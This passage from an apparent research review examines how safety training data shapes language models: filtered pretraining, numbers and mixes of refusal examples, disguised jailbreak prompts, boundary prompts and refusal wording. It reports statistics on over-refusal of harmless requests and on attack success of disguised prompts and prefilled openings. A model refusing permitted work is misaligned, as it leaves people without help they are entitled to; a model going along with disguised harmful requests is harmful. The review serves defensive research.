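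Their mathematical analysis of a one-layer model explains how this can happen. In a simplified case, a two-by-two table records how strongly each of two names, Alice and Bob, brings up each name as an answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the Alice-to-Bob entry to 1 but does not determine the Bob-to-Alice entry, x. Among the tables that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other.

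When the other two entries are 0, the norm is 1 + x for any x of 0 or more. This is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. The added statements set the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob entries to 1. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is then √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 1, so the model learns the reverse link even though no sentence stated it.

The full analysis assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which a pretrained model might do only roughly. Still, nothing in "The name of corzil is corzil" would cause a safety filter to remove it.

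### Harm that takes two steps

Li and colleagues also built a two-hop version of the world, in which compounds cause bodily changes called mediators, and pairs of mediators cause outcomes. Suppose arvon slows the pulse, corzil widens the blood vessels, and the two changes together cause fainting. The forbidden question is which two compounds cause fainting.

In this version, the training text includes reverse sentences for each separate step, even when the final outcome is unsafe. The text states that fainting comes from a slow pulse with widened vessels, and that a slow pulse comes from arvon. It leaves out only the complete chain from fainting back to the two compounds. This version is a better test of whether safe facts can combine into an unsafe answer, because the model has to join steps it has already seen in the right direction.

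A model trained only on safe data can still learn unsafe behaviour. A model with safety judgments only in its fine-tuning data gave the forbidden answer 64.2% of the time with one of the supplied openings and 2.2% with the other. Adding judgments to the pretraining text as well lowered these rates to 16.8% and 0.4%. The 16.8% rate is more than twice the 7.6% in the single-step world, so reflection gave less protection when the answer took two steps.

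It is still unknown whether the two-hop version changes the ranking of the five methods. Li and colleagues report no two-hop results for filtering or rewriting, and they left out the further fine-tuning test because they found the two-hop setting too unstable.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning together

The reflection method adds judgments in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues partly separated the effects of the two stages. In the single-step world, the model given judgments only in fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 44.2%, compared with 7.6% for the model given them at both stages. The filtered model, which had no judgments at either stage, had a rate of 30.6%, so adding them only in fine-tuning apparently didn't help and may have hurt.

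The choice of openings probably contributed. One of them imitates a favourable safety judgment, and a model that has learned to answer after such a judgment is likely to answer here too. When judgments were used only in fine-tuning, this opening succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the other.

The 1.7-billion-parameter models were the only ones that Li and colleagues tested with judgments in pretraining alone, which gave almost no protection against supplied openings. Judgments in fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of those openings from 65.2% to 18.2%, and judgments at both stages cut it to 6.4%. Fine-tuning alone therefore provided most of the protection in these models, whereas in the single-step world it apparently provided none.

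### Filtering and rewriting real text

The attack rates in MedSafetyWorld do not estimate how often a model trained on filtered web text would give unsafe answers. In the single-step world, every forbidden answer is one link away from a permitted fact, and that fact appears in the training data in over a thousand wordings. Dangerous knowledge on the web may be scattered, incomplete and much harder to assemble, but larger models may be better at assembling it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models could infer facts from hints spread across training documents, including that an unnamed city was Paris, but they did so unreliably, and smaller models were less reliable than larger ones.

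Filtering has worked well on at least one real subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with documents related to biological threats removed. The filtered models knew little about the subject and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them about it. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

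This result fits MedSafetyWorld better than it first appears to, because O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter was broad. It removed every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. That is closer to Filtering-plus, which also nearly ended the attacks, than to Filtering, which removed facts in one direction and kept them in the other. On real text, a broad filter also removes harmless material, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes.

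Findings on rewriting conflict more directly. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports attack success rates after harmless fine-tuning for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on web text. The rate was 38.8% with the raw text, 43.8% with only the safest part of it, and 33.6% when the training text also included rewritten versions of unsafe passages. Rewriting therefore worked better than filtering in that study, but worse in MedSafetyWorld, where the rates were 62.0% with rewriting and 43.2% with filtering.

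The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. An attack in MedSafetyWorld succeeds only if the model produces a particular fact, so a rewritten warning can do harm by preserving that fact. *Safety Pretraining* tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, many of which need no rare knowledge. For those requests, a careful discussion of a dangerous subject can give the model an example of how to respond, which it would not get if a filter removed the subject.

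## How many safety examples does a model need, and in what mix?

Models can still give harmful answers after their pretraining text has been filtered, so developers also teach refusal in fine-tuning and must choose how many refusals to include. The model may still answer harmful requests if there are too few, or refuse harmless ones if there are too many. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues measured both effects by varying the number of safety examples while keeping the general training data the same.

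### A few hundred refusals go a long way

The researchers added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on each mix. Two other models gave very similar results.

The copy trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training set, and was substantially lower with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%). The tests included 100 malicious instructions, 100 harmful questions and 178 requests for hateful text. Adding safety examples did not measurably reduce the quality of ordinary answers. A model acting as judge rated them above an older OpenAI model's answers 30.2% of the time without safety examples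 and 33.0% with 2,000.

Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. At 2,000, the model responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. With so few prompts, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so small differences between training-set sizes could be noise, but the overall rise is too large to be chance.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model over-refused because its training data had too few harmless prompts that look dangerous. If they are right, the over-refusal came more from this shortage than from the number of refusals in the data.

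A second experiment also suggested that the kind of example matters. The researchers trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?"), some on the same questions rewritten as instructions, and some on an even mix of the two. Models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the other two groups. The topics were the same, so these models had learned to refuse partly based on the form of the request.

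Later studies found a similar trade-off when they mixed safety examples into further fine-tuning for another purpose. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that safety gains shrank and over-refusal rose as the number of examples grew, and *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding more examples from a single safety dataset sometimes raised the attack success rate. The number of examples seems to matter less for comparing refusal styles. When Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 examples to 2,048, the ranking of the styles stayed the same.

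### Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless

A much larger experiment varied the kind of example directly. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, built WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 model-written safety examples of four kinds:

- **Plain harmful** prompts ask for something harmful directly, and the response is a refusal.
- **Plain harmless** prompts resemble them in wording or subject but deserve an answer. One asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi.
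- **Disguised harmful** prompts wrap a harmful request in tricks meant to get past a refusal, such as a claim that the answer is for research.
- **Disguised harmless** prompts use the same tricks around a request that deserves an answer.

A language model disguised harmful prompts by rewriting each one with two to seven tricks from real conversations in which users had tried to get harmful answers from chatbots.

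Jiang and colleagues then trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples plus different combinations of the four kinds. They had removed refusals from the general examples. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless ones. Lower is better in every column.

| Safety examples | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Plain harmless | Disguised harmless |
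|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples hardly protected the model against disguised requests, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Training on disguised examples carried over better to plain requests, cutting attack success from 59.1% to 20.8%, though training on plain examples cut it to 1.9%. Jain and colleagues' artificial-language model, whose safety data contained no disguised prompts, also carried out most of the disguised prompts in the test.

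In the last column, the effect of adding harmless counterparts depended strongly on whether the harmful training prompts were disguised. When they were disguised, adding the counterparts cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts by 52.0 points (from 54.8% to 2.8%). When they were plain, it cut refusals by only 0.8 points (from 2.0% to 1.2%). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 51.2 points. The model trained on plain examples had almost no over-refusal to correct because it had barely learned to refuse disguised prompts of any sort.

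Adding harmless examples slightly raised attack success on disguised harmful prompts, by 1.5 percentage points, whether or not the training set also had plain examples. That is about 30 more harmful answers on the 2,000 test prompts.

Adding disguised harmless examples also made the model safer against other kinds of disguise. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on 300 prompts made from jailbreak templates that people had written separately from the study's own rewriting process. The model trained only on disguised harmful examples gave harmful answers to 44.3% of these prompts, compared with 1.0% of the study's own disguised prompts. Adding disguised harmless examples reduced the rate on the templates to 16.0%. Without them, the model may have learned to refuse anything in the style of the rewritten prompts. Once harmless requests came in the same style, it had to judge the request itself,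 and that skill carries over better to other disguises.

### Did the training sets have equal numbers of examples?

The full mix had 50,000 examples of each kind, or 200,000 in all. If each kind always contributed 50,000, mixes of two kinds had 100,000 examples and sets with only one kind had 50,000. Some of the full mix's advantage could therefore come from its size.

It is fairer to compare two models trained on the same number of kinds of example. The model trained on plain and disguised harmful examples refused 54.4% of disguised harmless prompts. Replacing its plain harmful examples with disguised harmless ones cut this to 2.8%, but raised attack success on plain harmful prompts from 5.7% to 20.8%. Each kind of example mainly reduced errors on prompts of the same kind.

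Jiang and colleagues also ran a series of experiments with 150,000 general examples and a varying number of safety examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. At each total, they compared plain prompts, disguised prompts and a mix of both. The table gives attack success rates for the smallest and largest totals.

| Safety examples | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Human-written templates |
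|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 plain | 7.5% | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| 60,000 plain | 0.6% | 57.0% | 46.3% |
| 2,000 disguised | 32.1% | 10.8% | 42.0% |
| 60,000 disguised | 15.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 of both | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% |
| 60,000 of both | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Training on thirty times as many examples did not make up for a missing kind of example. A mixed set of 2,000 examples, 500 of each kind, protected against disguised prompts far better than 60,000 plain examples did (9.5% against 57.0%). It also protected against plain prompts better than 60,000 disguised examples did (6.9% against 15.7%).

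More data still helped once the training set included both kinds of examples. Increasing the number of mixed examples from 2,000 to 60,000 cut attack success on the human-written templates from 33.7% to 14.3%. This drop was larger, in percentage points, than the drop on prompts generated by the same process as the training data, so a developer who tested only on those prompts might stop adding data too early.

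In the earlier ablation, adding harmless examples doubled the size of the safety set, but the equal-total series shows that the number of safety examples cannot explain why the harmless ones helped with the human-written templates. A model trained on 30,000 disguised examples, half of them harmless, gave harmful answers to 18.0% of the templates. The rate was 44.3% for a model trained on far more disguised harmful examples, although safety examples made up a similar share of both training sets. The equal-total series has no runs with harmful examples alone, so it can't show how over-refusal would grow with their number.

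### The general data matters too

Neither the number of refusals in the training data nor their share of it can explain why one of Jiang and colleagues' models over-refused much less than Bianchi and colleagues' earlier model. Bianchi and colleagues' model over-refused on more than half of its XSTest prompts after training on 2,000 refusals, which made up 9% of its data. Jiang and colleagues' model, whose only safety data was plain harmful examples, refused 10.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 50,000 refusals, which made up about 14% of its data.

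The general data may explain part of the difference. Bianchi and colleagues used 20,000 instructions from one dataset, while Jiang and colleagues used 300,000 from many, including conversations, code and scientific documents. Training on a wider range of answered requests could make a model less likely to learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. But the studies also used different base models, versions of XSTest and ways of judging a refusal, so this is a guess.

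*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied only the share of general data in the safety training mix, from 10% to 60%, for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Over-refusal did not move steadily in one direction as the share rose, and the curve bent at 40% to 50%. Developers therefore can't assume that each increase in general data will bring a further improvement. The best share for this small model may not suit others, particularly since most of the other studies here use a much smaller proportion of safety data.

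### How similar the harmless examples have to be

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones take more work to write than general examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether they are worth the extra work. They explain over-refusal by noting that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, one of their training prompts asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Training the model to refuse this prompt can also link refusal to filing cabinets, documents and requests for step-by-step explanations. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

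To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from each training prompt and keep the rest. The filing-cabinet prompt became a request to explain how to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. A Llama 3 model with almost no refusal habits refused 3.6% of these prompts before safety training and 71.4% afterwards. After training, it refused only 45.4% of much looser paraphrases, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. The model was more likely to refuse a harmless prompt when it closely resembled something the model had learned to refuse.

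Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training data. They minimised

α · (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) · (loss on answers to harmless prompts),

where α sets the weight of the refusals. In one run the harmless part was about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, and in the other it was 248 matched prompts.

| Llama 3 model | Before safety training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
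|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: hard over-refusal test | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with about one ninetieth as much harmless data, but they also led to more harmful answers. The results were broadly similar with a Qwen model and with two other training methods, one of them a form of reinforcement learning.

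The general-data run is a weak baseline, though. The model refused nearly every school maths problem, which is strange after training that included thousands of ordinary answered requests. Bianchi and colleagues used the same kind of general data and did not see this behaviour. Because the formula weights the two parts separately, the 22,000 general examples may have counted for much less than their share of the data.

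In a smaller comparison that avoids that problem, Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with looser paraphrases. With the loosest paraphrases, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, slightly above the 57.2% in the run with 22,000 general examples. Attack success fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. The matched prompts therefore helped because they closely resembled the harmful ones.

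### Boundary prompts within a single topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but would still answer factual questions about the same political topics. In one of their boundary pairs, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a refugee policy, while the harmful prompt tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious.

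The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on more than 32,000 political refusals, with and without about 5,000 harmless prompts taken from pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. They then tested it on 1,539 new pairs. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data cut over-refusal from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users make each kind of request and how much damage a harmful answer would do.

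The improvement was largely limited to prompts near the boundary that the examples covered. In another pair of runs, a model trained with 5,000 general harmless examples still refused 53.0% of the harmless prompts in the political pairs. Adding 5,000 harmless boundary prompts to the training set cut this to 4.6%, but over-refusal on XSTest was 13.2% in both runs. Adding the same prompts to a second model's training set cut over-refusal on the political pairs from 82.0% to 28.7% and again left over-refusal on XSTest almost unchanged.

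To reduce refusals on XSTest, the researchers needed harmless prompts with alarming words like those in XSTest, such as "shoot" in a question about a game. General harmless examples also helped, especially when the model being trained had written the answers itself. With nearly the same 5,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% after training on another model's answers and 5.2% after training on its own. Its own answers had also passed an automatic check for refusals, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

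The harmless examples in this study trained the model to keep its outputs close to those of the original model, whereas the refusals trained it to produce a particular response. The results therefore show the effect of boundary prompts combined with this objective for harmless examples. Repeating some runs with a second random starting point changed over-refusal on the political pairs by at most 6.5 points, far less than the 28.7-point improvement.

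### Political refusals that seemed to make a model safe

In the same study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on about 40,000 refusals of political requests. Its average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1% on three general tests of harmful requests, which covered subjects far from politics. This training would look very successful if the researchers had measured only harmful answers.

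The model had also started to refuse many harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% (5 of the 250 safe prompts) to 74% (185). The model refused 84.8% of new harmful political requests, the kind it had trained on, which is not much higher than its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the apparent transfer of safety from politics to other subjects can't be separated from the rise in over-refusal. Any claim that a narrow safety dataset generalises widely therefore needs the same check on harmless prompts.

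### Choosing prompts on a fixed budget

If the kind of example matters so much, a developer who can use only a few might do better to choose them carefully. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,494 disguised harmful prompts collected from 32 papers. Prompts from different papers often looked different but produced similar activations in the model. Kang and colleagues reasoned that training on several prompts with similar activations would mostly teach the model the same thing.

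They therefore chose prompts by their activations. They represented each prompt as a point in a 25-dimensional space, where the dimensions are the main ways the model's activations varied. The researchers call these dimensions skills. The method repeatedly picks the prompt that is farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour. If prompts lay on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, a selection that starts at 0 would take 10 next and then 2, because 2 is farther from its nearest chosen neighbour than 1 or 9 is. A random choice of three could be 0, 1 and 2, which would leave out both prompts at the other end.

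Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a fixed set of harmless examples plus 50 to 100 disguised harmful ones, and counted refusals on 2,000 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Disguised harmful examples | Refusals, random choice | Refusals, spread-out choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 141 |
| 70 | 379 | 402 |
| 80 | 402 | 437 |
| 90 | 437 | 452 |
| 100 | 461 | 498 |

Choosing spread-out prompts worked better than choosing at random at every budget, both on this test and on a second test of 2,000 prompts, but the gains were small. On WildJailbreak, 70 chosen prompts worked exactly as well as 80 random ones, and 80 chosen prompts as well as 90. Doubling a random set from 50 to 100 raised the number of refusals from 125 to 461, an increase nine times as large as the largest gain from selection. When a model has seen almost no disguised prompts, adding more of them matters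 much more than choosing them well. The study does not report over-refusal, so some of the extra refusals could come from the model becoming more cautious overall.

### Amount, coverage or contrast?

The studies so far compare three properties of safety data: its amount, its coverage (how many kinds of harmful request it includes) and its contrast (whether it pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones). In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared safety data that varied in both amount and contrast. They trained a Llama 3.1 model and a Qwen3.5 model on several safety datasets, using either the whole dataset or a random sample of 2,400 examples.

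The researchers also built their own set of 2,400 prompts. Half were harmful, chosen to cover as many safety-related features of a model's activations as possible for their length, such as a feature that responds to mentions of biological weapons. The other half were harmless, but a language model rewrote them until a safety filter wrongly flagged them as harmful. The table gives averages over several tests.

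| Training set | Examples | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (refusals only), sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, whole | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak, whole | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |
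| Selected, half harmless | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |

Using eight times as many refusals changed little for Llama. For Qwen, it nearly halved the rate of unsafe answers but raised over-refusal by five points. Using more data from WildJailbreak, which includes harmless examples, lowered over-refusal in both models. The selected set had the lowest over-refusal in both models, even though WildJailbreak is more than a hundred times as large.

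Li, Yu and colleagues rank their selected set first overall, using a score that gives equal weight to unsafe answers and over-refusal. A developer mainly worried about unsafe answers would choose TRIDENT-Edge, which led to fewer in both models. The comparison also can't show how much of the selected set's advantage comes from contrast, because the set's harmless prompts closely resemble those in the over-refusal tests and its responses come from a newer teacher model than WildJailbreak's.

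Covering every kind of prompt is the best-supported way to reduce harmful answers. In Jiang and colleagues' runs with equal totals, 500 examples of each kind worked better than 60,000 examples that left one kind out. The first few examples of a kind help most, and each further example adds less. A few hundred examples per kind is a reasonable starting point for a model of this size, though unfamiliar disguises need more.

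Harmless examples reduced over-refusal far more when they closely resembled the harmful ones, and a few hundred or a few thousand were enough. Adding them usually made models refuse fewer harmful requests, although in Jiang and colleagues' study it also made the model safer against human-written jailbreak templates.

No study has varied all three properties together. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but their ablation tested only seven of the sixteen possible combinations of the four kinds of example. It did not test both harmful kinds with only plain harmless examples. That test would be especially useful to developers because it would show whether plain harmless prompts can replace disguised ones, which are harder to produce. The political boundary prompts had no effect on XSTest, which suggests that plain prompts cannot.

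## Does the wording of a refusal change what a model learns?

Kim and Kim measured how much the wording of refusals matters by editing only the responses to harmful prompts. Most refusals combine a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues published, 1,922 of 2,163 responses open with a refusal and then explain it.

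### Three ways to edit a refusal

Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the middle or the end. They also removed either the statement or the rationale. Finally, they removed the statement and rewrote the rationale to either name the requested act or avoid naming it. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the generic one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

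They trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model complied with.

| Response to harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
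| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale only, naming the act | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Moving the statement away from the opening raised compliance in all four models, even though the wording barely changed. Removing it raised compliance further, and naming the act gave the best result in every model. For Llama, the top and bottom rows differ by about 100 of the 250 prompts. A rationale that names counterfeiting shows the model what was wrong with that particular prompt, whereas "this kind of behavior" could follow any harmful prompt and is almost a stock phrase itself.

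The advantage of rationales alone also appeared in much larger models. Compliance rose from 50% to 75% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and from 42% to 79% in a Qwen model with 72 billion.

The effect of the rationale reversed as the amount of safety data grew. With the original 256 safety examples, removing the rationale from the full response raised Llama's compliance by 9 points. With 2,048, removing it lowered compliance by 19 points, from 35% to 16%. When Llama was trained on rationales alone, its compliance was almost the same with both amounts of data (71% and 70%), though in the other three model families compliance fell by 7 to 11 points with the larger amount. So a developer who tested only the small dataset might conclude that explanations make over-refusal worse, even though they prevent much of it in the larger one.

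All these models had very little safety training. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the safe prompts, more than any of the edited versions, and with 7% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Its training data is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording of its refusals contributed to these results.

### The cost in safety

On AdvBench, every version of the Llama model complied with 2% to 4% of the harmful prompts. On a second test, MaliciousInstruct, rationales alone raised harmful compliance compared with the full response, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, with little or no change for Gemma and Qwen. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so these rises amount to only four and six more harmful answers.

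The rise was smaller when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison. Llama's rate went from 0% to 2%, and the other models' rates didn't change. But the rise was larger in some of the runs with more safety data. Mistral trained on 512 rationales complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 3% when trained on 512 full responses. At 2,048 examples, the rates were 4% and 3%. Training on rationales instead of full responses may make models comply with more harmful requests, but the increase is small and varies a lot between runs.

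Kim and Kim also ran four tests that include disguised or unusually phrased harmful requests. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance.

| Response to harmful prompts | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 25% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Rationale only | 20% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| Statement, then rationale | 21% | 16% | 14% | 16% |

Removing the rationale made three of the four models easier to trick, but removing the statement did not. This weakness was barely visible on AdvBench, where the statement-only models complied with at most 5% of prompts. An explanation may help the model connect the refusal with the purpose of the request, which stays the same when the request is disguised.

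The wording of refusals showed no consistent effect on general abilities, but some scores differed by more than the "negligible differences" Kim and Kim describe. Qwen's accuracy on school maths problems was 82% after training on statements and 69% after training on rationales. Gemma's was 58% after statements and 65% after rationales. Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance.

### What counts as a refusal if the model never says no?

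Because a rationale-only model warns without explicitly refusing, Kim and Kim defined refusal by content. Their judge model counted a response to a harmful prompt as compliance if it contained any attempt to give the requested information, even after an apology, and as refusal otherwise. It classified 98% of 120 responses with known labels correctly. The keyword list that Xue and colleagues used for scoring would miss many of the rationale-only model's refusals. OpenAI's safe completions, which are meant to be as helpful as possible while remaining safe, also have to be judged by content.

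For harmless prompts, Kim and Kim used a stricter standard and counted any response with an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal. Asked about shooting a goal in football, one model apologised that it had no physical abilities and then gave tips on technique. Under the judge's instructions this is a refusal, although many users would be satisfied with the tips.

This standard could favour the rationale-only models, because a model trained to open with "I'm sorry" is more likely to apologise before helping. The human check does not rule this out, because all 550 responses rated by the five graduate students came from the rationale-only Llama model, and the students had similarly strict instructions. The strict judge agreed well with the students (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Under the looser standard, the rationale-only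 Llama model's compliance on XSTest rises from 71% to 81%. Kim and Kim do not report the corresponding figure for a model trained on refusal statements, whose compliance could rise by more.

One control largely answers this objection. It put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in place of a refusal. The phrase contains no apology or warning for a strict judge to penalise, yet Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% for full refusals. The strict standard therefore probably did not create the gap, though it may exaggerate it.

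Judges can also be biased on the harmful prompts. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology added to one of them. Most judges tended to rate the apologetic version as safer. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, and judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less biased. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in several dedicated safety classifiers. It probably arose because refusals in the classifiers' training data were almost never labeled harmful. A judge with this bias would make models trained on apologies look safer than they are, which could explain part of the rise on MaliciousInstruct.

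### How a polite phrase can make a model refuse

Like Xue and colleagues, Kim and Kim attribute over-refusal to models associating refusal with the wording of harmful prompts. They argue that stock refusal phrases encourage this association. In safety data, the same phrase follows many prompts that contain words such as "kill" and "steal", so a model can fit the data by learning to produce the phrase whenever such a word appears, without working out what the user wants.

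To test this, they chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and made one version of the rationale-only data for each. In each version, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained that version's word. They then tested every model on 50 harmless questions for each word. When the statement was added to the "shoot" responses, Llama's compliance on harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%. In the other four versions, its compliance on those questions stayed at 88% to 90%.

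The result for "money" is less clear. Compliance on those questions fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied "money", but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four versions. Only 6 points of the drop, or three questions, are specific to the word. Still, across four models and five words, the version with the statement attached to a word always had the lowest, or tied for the lowest, compliance on that word's questions.

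The repeated opening does not have to be a refusal, as the results with the neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!" show. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the rationale-only model recommended epoxy putty. The model trained with the neutral phrase began with it, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and advised calling a plumber. The phrase always came before a warning in that model's safety data, so a warning was the likely continuation once the model had produced the phrase.

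Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, showed that the opening words of a response can get their effect from the training data. When they started a base model's response with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both harmless and harmful requests. In a separate maths experiment, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of training text, where "okay" often began worked solutions. When made to open its answers with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems in a maths test, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

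Rationales are longer than refusal statements, so Kim and Kim also tested the effect of length by cutting each rationale to its first sentence. The shortened rationales averaged 98 characters, against 89 for the statements. Llama's compliance on XSTest was 74% after training on the shortened rationales, compared with 71% for full rationales and 48% for statements, so length cannot explain the gap. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not close the gap either.

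Replacing the stock refusal phrase with 15 different statements reduced over-refusal in some models but made some comply with more harmful requests. Compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 55% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, but did not change for Gemma. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10% for Mistral and from 1% to 6% for Gemma. Removing the refusal statement altogether reduced over-refusal more, with a smaller loss of safety.

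The internal evidence is weaker. Kim and Kim measured each model's uncertainty about its first token as the entropy −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain. On harmful prompts it averaged 0.04 for the Llama model trained on full refusals and 1.11 for the rationale-only model, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens. But a model that learns to open every refusal in nearly the same way must become certain of its opening, so low entropy doesn't show what caused it to refuse. Kim and Kim also blanked out parts of harmless prompts, which gave more informative results. The full-refusal model was mainly sensitive to an alarming word in 48 of 79 prompts, and the rationale-only model in none.

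Learned links between words and refusals are probably not the whole explanation, because a similar gap appears without any training. Kim and Kim put five worked examples, three of them refusals, in the prompt of the original Llama base model. The model complied with 52% of XSTest's safe prompts when the refusals had both parts and 81% when they had only rationales. Three refusals can hardly teach a separate association for each alarming word. The model may instead copy the opening from the examples, which then leads it to refuse.

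Some over-refusal may also come from fine-tuning on refusals in general. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports, for example, that the probability of refusal rose early in such training even for ordinary prompts.<br>

### The first few tokens

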